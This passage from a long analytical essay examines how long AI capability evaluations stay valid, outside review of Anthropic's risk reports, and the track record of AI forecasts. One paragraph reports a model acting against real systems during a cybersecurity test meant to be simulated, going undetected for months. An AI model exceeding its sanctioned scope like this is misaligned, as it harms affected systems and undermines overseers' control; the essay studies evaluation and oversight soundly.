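However, the finding was becoming less relevant to Anthropic as a whole. METR began its review on 6 March and delivered it 52 days later, on 27 April. On 7 April, Anthropic had published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a newer model that METR's review does not cover. When this outside confirmation arrived, Opus 4.6 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model.

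Anthropic answered METR's questions with more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient on its own. METR also published a second version of the review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. It expected Anthropic to disclose the missing answer and specify that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements in supporting software. These changes would make the description of the survey more accurate but would not fix its questions. For future surveys, METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording and an option for a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency.

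By August, the evidence was harder to interpret. Anthropic again concluded that it had not crossed the research threshold, but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment", SiliconANGLE reported. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated.

Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the research threshold. If Anthropic mistakenly finds that a model is below the threshold, nobody else is required to check that finding. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April, a trust that oversees the company can request a review anyway. It had not done so for the August report, although METR did review part of it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI of the version that took effect in February, concluded that risk reports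 still depended largely on what the company said about itself.

### How a small budget delays detection

The validity formula assumes that a new test will detect when a model crosses the threshold. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) models what happens when evaluators cannot afford the tasks they need, extending Bova's earlier work with Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han.

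Bova uses the seven-month doubling time from Kwa and colleagues to predict AI ability every three months from 2025 to 2030. Using the same data, he finds that tasks that take people twice as long cost about twice as much to run on an AI model. A full evaluation at each date includes tasks that the model completes between 10% and 90% of the time. Evaluators with less money drop the hardest tasks first.

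The effect of a budget cut can be worked out from the success curve used earlier, with a slope of 0.86. For a model with a ten-hour horizon, the full evaluation runs from tasks of about 47 minutes to tasks of 129 hours. The longest tasks take most of the money, so a smaller budget shortens the range like this:

| Share of the full budget | Longest task in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| 100% | 129 hours |
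| 50% | 65 hours |
| 10% | 14 hours |
| 1% | 2 hours |

Even a tenth of the budget pays for tasks slightly longer than the horizon, which are the most informative ones.

Bova then simulates the tests and compares two ways of scoring them. The first fits a success curve, as METR does, and checks whether the horizon has passed 2^20 seconds, or about 12 days. It detects the crossing at the right time even with large budget cuts. The second, which Bova regards as an extension of common practice, adds up success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Without the hardest tasks, a model cannot earn the points that would take it over the threshold, so this method detects the crossing late or, in many simulations, not at all.

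The second result is a useful warning for any policy that defines danger as a percentage of a fixed set of tasks. The first result is probably too favourable to the curve, because Bova generates the simulated results from the same kind of curve that the method then fits, and he keeps its slope fixed. Real models are less regular, and METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was very wide because METR had few long tasks. Bova's costs also leave out staff time and the work of eliciting a model's best performance, although he suggests adding both.

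### Confidence that declines with time

In *The AI Evaluability Gap*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) start from the decision an organisation has to make, such as whether to keep a system in use, rather than from the model. The organisation may go ahead only if its confidence that the evidence justifies the decision is above a threshold τ. They call confidence below τ an "evaluability gap". Confidence declines as users adapt, developers retrain models and the surroundings change. Once it falls to τ, the organisation has to certify the system again.

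As an illustration, they let confidence fall exponentially from a starting value c₀. If it halves every H months, recertification is due after

H × log₂(c₀/τ) months

This has the same form as T × log₂(K/C), except that confidence falls towards a threshold instead of rising towards one, as capability does. With a starting confidence of 95% and a half-life of 12 months, confidence reaches 80% after three months. If the decision requires 90%, the finding expires in less than a month. More serious decisions require higher confidence, so the same evidence becomes too weak to support them sooner.

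Srivastava and Sah conclude that the time between certifications should depend on the measured rate of decline, not a fixed schedule. They expect a simple classifier in stable conditions to keep its certification for years, while an AI agent in a changing market might need a new one within weeks. The principle is sound, but they do not measure the rate for any system, and they acknowledge that real decline is often sudden. Their exponential curve for confidence also falls to zero, although they say confidence should fall only to what it would be without the old evidence.

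Their model assumes that no new evidence arrives, but ordinary use supplied new evidence for the review of Opus 4.6. A developer that tracks incidents and user reports can sometimes renew a finding without repeating the original tests, as long as harmful behaviour would be visible in those records.

### Do warning signs come early enough?

Many safety policies assume that milder abilities will appear before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, break this assumption into parts. The dangerous ability must require the milder one, evaluators must be able to elicit the milder one, and the gap between the two must be large enough that tests, at the frequency they are run, detect the milder ability before the dangerous one appears.

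If a warning sign appears the day after a test, the developer finds it I months later and then needs r months to act. To meet the last condition, the sign must therefore appear at least (I + r)/T doublings before capability reaches the dangerous level, where T is the doubling time in months. This gives the same ratios as the table of retesting intervals. With tests every six months, about three months needed to act, and a four-month doubling time, the sign has to appear before capability reaches about a fifth of the dangerous level.

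Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify such a gap, because no method predicts its size or even its existence. The same underlying improvement might produce both abilities at once. An AI system acting on its own might also reach a dangerous result without using any of the abilities on the evaluators' list.

Events in 2026 give the assumption some support in research automation. In February, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its research threshold. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model instead of relying only on that judgement. The warning came well before METR's October finding that progress had roughly doubled. But part of the warning was that the tests had saturated, which means the same tests cannot provide the next warning.

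In April 2026, one of Anthropic's models acted against real systems during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic's account, as summarised in a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, is that the incident went undetected for about three months and that the company began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If capability doubles every four months, it grows 1.7-fold in three. More frequent tests would not have helped, because the evidence was already in the transcripts. Axios reports that in August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

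Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify each assumption behind a safety finding, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing and justifying the assumptions would take little effort, and it would have exposed the missing argument about AI research as a proxy before METR pointed it out. The requirement to halt development is harder to apply to one company. Anthropic objects that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This objection supports applying the rule to all developers at once, but it doesn't make the assumption about early warnings more reliable.

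### What frequent testing costs

Rushed tests can be worse than old ones. If a hurried evaluation elicits only half of a model's ability, K/C looks twice as large as it is, and the finding appears to stay valid for T months longer than it does. With a four-month doubling time, that error is four months, which is more than the three months a developer gains by testing every three months instead of every six. Anthropic's decision to lengthen its interval was therefore defensible if the extra time improved elicitation, although the longer interval requires a larger safety margin.

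More tests also produce more false alarms. If each round has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a safe model over the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 10% with two independent rounds and 46% with twelve. If developers respond to each alarm with an expensive delay, they may start finding reasons to dismiss alarms.

Running 100 tasks with very large token budgets would cost $250,000, as calculated earlier from AISI's results, so monthly rounds would cost $3 million a year. A leading developer can afford that more easily than a nonprofit evaluator. Trials with people are slower, and Anthropic did not repeat its trial of planning biological attacks for Opus 4.6, relying instead on the results for Claude Opus 4. This was reasonable because it already applied stronger safeguards to both models. Progress can overturn a finding that a model is below a threshold, but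 rarely a finding that it is above one, so a developer can skip a test if it assumes the model is above the threshold and protects it accordingly. It still has to test whether the safeguards work.

A developer can also save money by varying the interval between tests. After a fresh measurement, the validity formula gives a longest safe wait of T × log₂(K/C) − r. With a four-month doubling time and three months to respond, this is 13 months for a model at a sixteenth of the threshold, five months at a quarter and one month at half. Cheap automated tests between the full ones can reveal whether a new harness or a sudden jump in capability has shortened the wait. At about 60% of the threshold the wait falls to zero, and the developer has to strengthen its safeguards without waiting for another test.

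## How past forecasts of AI turned out

A developer that schedules its tests by the rate of progress and anyone who extends a trend from an old measurement both have to forecast that rate. Since 2022, several groups have published forecasts of AI that look between a few months and three years ahead, and later compared them with the outcomes.

### A tournament in 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and the developments behind them. Participants tried to persuade one another and could revise their answers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

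By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's analysis of AI progress covers four results. Three are scores on MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

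| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress. One outcome with a probability of 25% would not be very surprising, but here progress was faster than expected in all four cases. If the four outcomes were independent, the probability of all of them occurring would be 0.2% according to the experts' forecasts and 0.003% according to the superforecasters'. They are not independent, because one general advance in language models could raise every score. If all four always occurred together, the joint probability could be as high as the smallest of the four individual probabilities, which is 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of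 65 if the outcomes are independent, but by less than four if they always occur together.

The tournament's participants had some warning from an earlier contest to forecast scores on MATH and MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the first year's scores were far into the upper tail of the forecasts. That result became public around mid-2022, while the tournament was under way.

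### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, whose accuracy would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

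The questions on climate technology suggest how the experts' lead disappeared. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. Experts expected more technological change than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better record on AI may come partly from a general expectation of fast progress, and four related questions aren't enough to distinguish the effect of that expectation from the effect of knowing about AI.

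Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change (persistence) and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules do well on slow-moving quantities and on unlikely events that don't happen, which many of the questions concerned. These results don't justify using persistence for AI benchmarks, where scores rose more than most participants predicted. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups, but the medians still did not clearly beat trend extension.

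Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so a planner can't use the results to decide whose long-range estimates to trust. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters put the probability of this at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

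### Benchmark scores one year ahead

The AI Digest survey from around the start of 2025, whose revenue question showed the effect of an old baseline, also covered five benchmarks. Its 421 respondents came mainly through the site's newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they were far more confident of rapid progress than most people.

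A second set of forecasts, from February 2025, used statistics instead of judgement. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted scores for January 2026 in two steps:

z = c × x + d

y = σ(e × z + f)

Here x is a model's release date and z is its Elo rating, which is based on people's comparisons of two models' answers and doesn't depend on the benchmark. The S-shaped function σ converts the rating into a benchmark score y, and the researchers estimated c, d, e and f from existing models. They made one forecast for a simple harness and another for the best public harnesses because the choice of harness greatly affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their own harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

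The table compares the survey's medians and the statistical forecasts for the best harnesses with the scores Epoch AI recorded for the end of 2025. RE-Bench measures research engineering on a scale where 0 is the starting program's score and 1 is a human expert's. OSWorld consists of simple tasks on a computer desktop.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | End of 2025 |
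|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 0.73 (little elicitation) | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | – | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | – | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecasts were much more accurate than assuming no change from the latest scores in the table. On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the medians missed by 10 points on average, while a no-change forecast would have missed by 30. The advantage was smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where respondents expected a gain of 16 points over o3 and the actual gain was nine.

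Some of these outcomes are less certain than they look. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%. It then corrected that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. OSWorld's makers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had run the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on them.

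Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may also partly explain why the forecast for it was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had kept scores near 80%, because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in Epoch's own runs. About a month later, OpenAI published its audit, which found tests that reject correct solutions in about 16% of the problems. Both findings can be right, because models that had seen a problem in training might still pass such a test. The forecast of 88% may therefore have been close to the highest score a programmer could get without having seen the problems before.

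On Cybench, many respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they could suggest dangerous abilities. Others judged the tasks to be hard without extrapolating from the trend in scores. But the statistical method did not account for companies' motives, and it made nearly the same error. It also overshot on SWE-bench Verified by almost the same amount as the survey. Because the two methods made such similar errors, their agreement is little more evidence than one forecast alone.

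Pimpale and colleagues had backtested their method on 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted it to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group and predicted the one after. The typical error for leading models was 9.5 percentage points. The method's forecasts for the two benchmarks scored in percentages were six points too high and 16 too low, a typical error of 12 points, which is not much worse. But some backtest windows lasted only two months, the backtest used question-answering benchmarks rather than agent tasks, and two outcomes are too few to confirm an error rate.

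Their RE-Bench forecast did worse. They expected models to reach the human expert's level around December 2026, but models reached it about a year earlier. That was still inside the 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which made it easy to satisfy and of little use for planning.

### Risk levels and public concern

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings during 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas.

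| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Unresolved |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

All three questions with an answer resolved "yes". The medians imply a 12% chance of that if the questions were independent, and a 30% chance if they were as strongly correlated as possible. Neither probability is low enough to show that respondents were badly calibrated.

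On the biological question, a model could earn the high rating either by helping experts develop a new kind of threat or by giving real help to people with only basic training. Many respondents argued that models would not invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but they underestimated the help to non-experts. The outcome also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own models, and a precautionary rating counts as a "yes" even if the ability is unproven.

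The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. Models may or may not have become more persuasive in the sense respondents had in mind. A forecast tied to one company's rating can be scored only while the company keeps publishing that rating. Dropping such questions could distort an evaluator's record if companies tend to remove categories where ratings are about to rise, though this single case is no sign that they do.

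Respondents' largest overestimate was of public concern. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, which was 3.2 times the actual result of 0.625%. A forecast of no change from 2024 would have been too low by a factor of about 1.5. In a poll of 1,000 people, the difference between 0.4% and 0.625% is about two people, so the poll is a crude gauge of how much the public thinks about AI.

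### AI 2027 and the pace of events

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might progress until it automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first nine months with what happened.

They estimated a pace for each number in the scenario. A pace of 1 means that events kept up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, in the scenario the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, about six months after publication, so the pace on this simple comparison was about one third. Their overall estimate was 0.65.

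This figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But seven of them concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as expected, so the authors averaged within each category first and got between 58% and 66%. They prefer these lower figures because they care more about what AI can do than about how much computing power companies buy.

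How accurate a single prediction looks depends on which measurement is used. AI 2027 predicted that agents would rise from 72% to 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. Its authors used a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, which is 19% of the predicted gain. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, gives the same model 80%, or 62% of the gain, probably because it accepts results obtained with more computing per task. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the central forecast from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

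Uplift in AI research had one of the lowest paces, at 17%. An author explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the level of uplift, not its growth rate. The group had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the grading shows almost no progress even if uplift grew at the expected rate.

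OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The authors also judged most of their descriptions accurate, including their description of agents that impress in demonstrations but fail unpredictably in use. They clearly overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which they had put at three to nine months and now estimate at two months or less. They were grading their own work, and they acknowledge that some descriptions were already true at publication.

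In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% for projections. Not all of this increase reflects faster progress, because the group had also changed what it graded. It had dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the slow one for SWE-bench Verified, and the compute predictions for late 2025, and it now graded uplift separately for public and internal models. The choice of average in the first grading made at least as much difference as the rise from 65% to 75%. The largest error this time was in the prediction about public attention to AI, and a predicted centralisation of Chinese AI companies had apparently not happened.

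The authors use the pace to move the scenario's later dates:

new date = start + (scenario date − start) / pace

They count 21 months from the scenario's start to an AI that a leading company would rather keep for coding than its human programmers. At 0.75 times the scenario's pace, reaching that point takes 28 months, until around August 2027. At 0.9 it arrives in March 2027, and at 0.7 in October. The calculation assumes that the ratio stays constant, although the scenario's progress speeds up sharply once AI does most of the research. Results from the early months, before that speedup, cannot be used to test the later part of the scenario.

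A pace of 65% does not mean that the authors' own forecasts were wrong by a third. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. Lifland himself expected a superhuman coder in 2030, later than the scenario. The AI Futures Project, which found that 2025 was slower than its scenario, also reported in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding agents had improved faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

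### Ten tasks for 2026

Besides the time-horizon forecast that soon looked too low, Cotra's January 2026 predictions covered ten tasks, two in each of five fields. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task in each field by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. She reviewed the predictions that August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Task | Probability | Status on 13 August |
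|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Done |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | Unclear |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Not yet, but close |
| Make a simple visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Probably done |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 IMO | 80% | Done |
| Play the card game Slay the Spire 2 like a top player | 20% | Not yet |
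| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Far from done |
| Make a short film of festival quality | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a long, high-quality text game | 20% | Not yet |
| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal | 20% | Ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress was furthest ahead of her predictions in mathematics. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that formal proof checkers confirmed, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. Cotra had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, so she considers her prediction beaten in substance, even if the agents could not write the paper.

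The number of completed tasks alone does not show that progress was faster. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year, or three by 13 August if successes arrive evenly. The table has two definite successes and three doubtful ones, so the true number could be anywhere from two to five. Her estimate rests instead on her judgement of how early and how clearly the individual tasks were completed. She delegated much of the checking to two AI models, which gave different answers about the birthday party.

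She also cautions that she chose tasks that are easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with suppliers and guests, and AI was nowhere near doing it alone. However, people she respects had told her in January that her predictions were somewhat too optimistic about AI.

Her numerical forecasts also had mixed results. In Planned Obsolescence, she expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. When the AI Futures Project published its mid-year update, the score was 161, close to where a steady rise to 169 would have put it. Her median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December was $110 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone had already reached $105 billion in August, according to Epoch AI.

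### Patterns in the errors

Past forecasts of AI have erred in both directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Cotra's forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark in the AI Digest survey, then too low in 2026. Adding a fixed amount to every forecast to correct for the 2022 error would have made *AI 2027* less accurate. The direction of the error depends on the forecaster as well as on how AI develops, and people who write scenarios of rapid change start with higher expectations than most.

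These comparisons contain much less information than the number of questions suggests. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent questions. Nobody has measured ρ for these forecasts. If it is 0.5, the survey's five benchmarks are worth 1.7 independent ones and the tournament's four AI questions 1.6. Having 421 respondents does not help, since they all forecast the same outcomes. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that forecasters always underestimate AI, because a few clear counterexamples can do that, but it is too thin to estimate an average bias.

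Year-ahead forecasts seem to have been better for benchmark scores than for wider effects. In the AI Digest survey, respondents' 80% intervals contained the outcome an average of 81% of the time across the five benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. Epoch AI suggests that respondents had less good data to extrapolate from on real-world effects. But the figures vary within each group, and the figure for one benchmark, Cybench, was only 70%.

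Percentages can also make a miss look small. Respondents expected models to leave 38% of Cybench unsolved, but the models left 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of 2.1. The revenue forecast was off by a factor of 1.9, and revenue was among the most accurate predictions in *AI 2027*. The evidence for a difference between forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of real effects therefore comes mostly from one survey. It had two numerical questions about effects, and the forecasts for them missed in opposite directions.

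Changes in method offer a better explanation for some of the large misses. The tournament's participants finished almost two years before the first reasoning models, and their biggest surprise was the olympiad result, which came from such models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, and the forecasts were too low on two of three benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) points out that OpenAI announced o3 while the AI Digest survey was open, which allows a closer comparison. On FrontierMath, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median after it was about 10% too high. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 people answered before o3 and 275 after, so the two groups were largely different people, but they answered the same question with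 the same deadline.

Forecasters can also overreact to a sudden improvement. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by December, but they reached only 40.7%. He thinks he gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump. That jump was also partly an artefact, because OpenAI had measured o3's 24% score itself, while Epoch AI's own best score for the model was 18.7%.

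A change of method cannot explain every long-range miss. GPT-4, a larger model of the existing kind, scored 86.4% on MMLU less than five months after the tournament closed. The forecasts made before reasoning models appeared were also mostly the longest-range ones, so the records are not enough to separate the effect of reasoning models from the effect of forecasting further ahead.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021, may be an exception. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, he says that its "bureaucracies" of AI models correspond to what people now call agent scaffolding. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the scenario could pass for a garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. However, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027* wrote that assessment, and the scenario became famous because it had aged well. Nobody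 has collected the other scenarios from 2021 to see how many aged badly.

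## How to correct a forecast with a track record

A record of past errors can show a forecaster how wide a range to give. If most of the errors go in one direction, the record can also show how far to move the central value. But a short, selective or outdated record can make the next forecast worse, so the size of the correction should depend on how much evidence there is.

### Three ways to score a forecast

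The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability for a yes-or-no event:

(p − o)²

The Brier score for a forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0. AI Digest's respondents gave median probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three rises in OpenAI's risk ratings, and all three happened. The medians' Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12, with an average of 0.26. This is slightly worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. Published scores are not always comparable, because some researchers double the formula. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2, in which a 50% forecast scores 0.5.

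The logarithmic score uses only the probability q that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

−ln(q)

A lower score is again better. The two scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. The table shows scores for the 2022 tournament's forecasts of whether an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025.

| Group | Probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
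|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |

The superforecasters' Brier score is 14% worse than the experts', but their logarithmic score is 54% worse. The logarithmic score is therefore more useful for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a lot. However, a single forecast of 0% for something that happens gives an infinite score, which makes any average that includes it infinite too. With either score, forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe.

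For numerical forecasts, interval coverage is the share of ranges that contain the outcome. About eight of ten 80% ranges should contain it. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have six or fewer that do about 12% of the time, so ten ranges are a weak test. Readers should also check the width of the ranges, because a forecaster could reach 80% coverage by giving eight ranges from zero to infinity and two that are far too narrow.

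### From past errors to a new range

The correction starts with resolved forecasts that had the same lag as the new one. For each of them, the forecaster calculates

e = g(outcome) − g(forecast)

where g puts the values on a scale on which errors of the same size mean the same thing. Logarithms suit revenue and time horizons, which grow by multiplication. Log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)), suit benchmark percentages because they keep the corrected forecast between 0% and 100%. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

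The average of the errors, b, estimates the bias, and their standard deviation, s, measures the spread. The new forecast then becomes

centre = g(new forecast) + w × b

range = centre ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of past errors, and w runs from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a full shift). The factor 1 + 1/n allows for uncertainty about the bias after a full shift. For an 80% range, the multiplier t is 1.28 with a very long record but 1.64 with four errors, because four errors give only a rough estimate of the spread. The last step is to convert the results back to the original units.

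Forecasters should correct known mistakes before they calculate anything. For example, if the next survey gives a current starting figure for revenue, it would be wrong to raise the next revenue forecast to make up for AI Digest's outdated one.

### The Federal Reserve's ranges

Central banks use this approach. Since late 2007, the committee that sets US interest rates has published the size of past forecasting errors next to its economic projections. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) describes the method. It uses the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, over the previous 20 years.

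The method groups errors by how far ahead the forecast was made and by the time of year it was published. For unemployment forecasts published in the fourth quarter, the RMSE was 0.13 percentage points for the current year, 0.80 for the next year and 1.90 for three years ahead. Pooling these errors would make the forecast ranges far too wide for the current year and too narrow for three years ahead. The RMSE three years ahead was also slightly larger than the standard deviation of unemployment itself, 1.8 points, so forecasts that far ahead explained little or none of its normal variation.

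If errors follow a normal curve, about 70% of outcomes should fall within one RMSE of the forecast. In the committee's projections from 2007 onwards, the shares were 72% for economic growth, 78% for unemployment and 75% for inflation. Reifschneider and Tulip prefer past errors to forecasters' own sense of uncertainty because people regularly give ranges that are too narrow, even when they are experts or someone has warned them. AI Digest's respondents also gave revenue ranges that were too narrow.

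The committee supplements these ranges with its members' judgement. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (June 2025) gave a median forecast of 4.4% for unemployment at the end of 2027, with a 70% range from 2.5% to 6.3%. Of the 19 members, 15 considered current uncertainty higher than the average of the past 20 years, so the range, which is based on the track record, may be too narrow.

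The committee has too few long-range forecasts of its own, so it uses the records of other forecasters, including the Congressional Budget Office and private surveys. Reifschneider and Tulip justify this by showing that the forecasters were about equally accurate. AI forecasters have varied more in accuracy, and their errors have gone in both directions. A forecaster with no track record could reasonably assume that their own errors will be of typical size, but not that they will go in a particular direction.

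### A worked correction

Four of the benchmarks in AI Digest's survey are scored in percent. The table shows the errors in the median forecasts for the end of 2025, converted to log-odds.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 | −0.55 |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | +20.0 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 | +0.57 |
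| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 | +0.03 |

The mean error is +0.27 in log-odds, so the forecasts were too low on average. The standard deviation is 0.68, which gives the mean a standard error of 0.68/√4 = 0.34. The 95% interval for the bias runs from −0.81 to +1.35, so we cannot tell from these four forecasts whether respondents tend to guess too low or too high.

Suppose the same kind of survey now gives a median of 60% for some benchmark a year ahead. That is 0.41 in log-odds, and a full shift raises it to 0.67, or 66%. The 80% range extends 1.64 × 0.68 × √1.25 = 1.25 in each direction, from about 36% to 87%. Without a shift, the forecaster measures the spread around zero and gets a range of about 36% to 80%. Shifting therefore raises the upper end by seven points and barely changes the lower end.

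Scores on RE-Bench, the survey's fifth benchmark, can exceed 100%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the highest possible score at about 1.82, and some respondents forecast more than that. Measured as shares of 1.82, the median forecast of 1.1 and the outcome of 1.13 give an error of +0.07 in log-odds. Including RE-Bench would lower the mean error to +0.23.

The result also depends on how the outcomes are measured. With Epoch AI's original OSWorld score of 66.3%, the mean error on the four benchmarks is +0.19 instead of +0.27.

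### Whether to shift at all

Shifting a forecast by the full estimated bias removes the true bias but adds the error in the estimate. On average, this helps only if the true bias is larger than the estimate's standard error, which is 0.34 in this example. In a rough test on the four benchmarks, correcting each forecast by the mean error of the other three raises the typical error from 0.65 to 0.79. SWE-bench Verified does worst because its forecast was already too high and the correction would have raised it further.

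A partial shift is a compromise. One common choice for the weight is

w = τ² / (τ² + s²/n)

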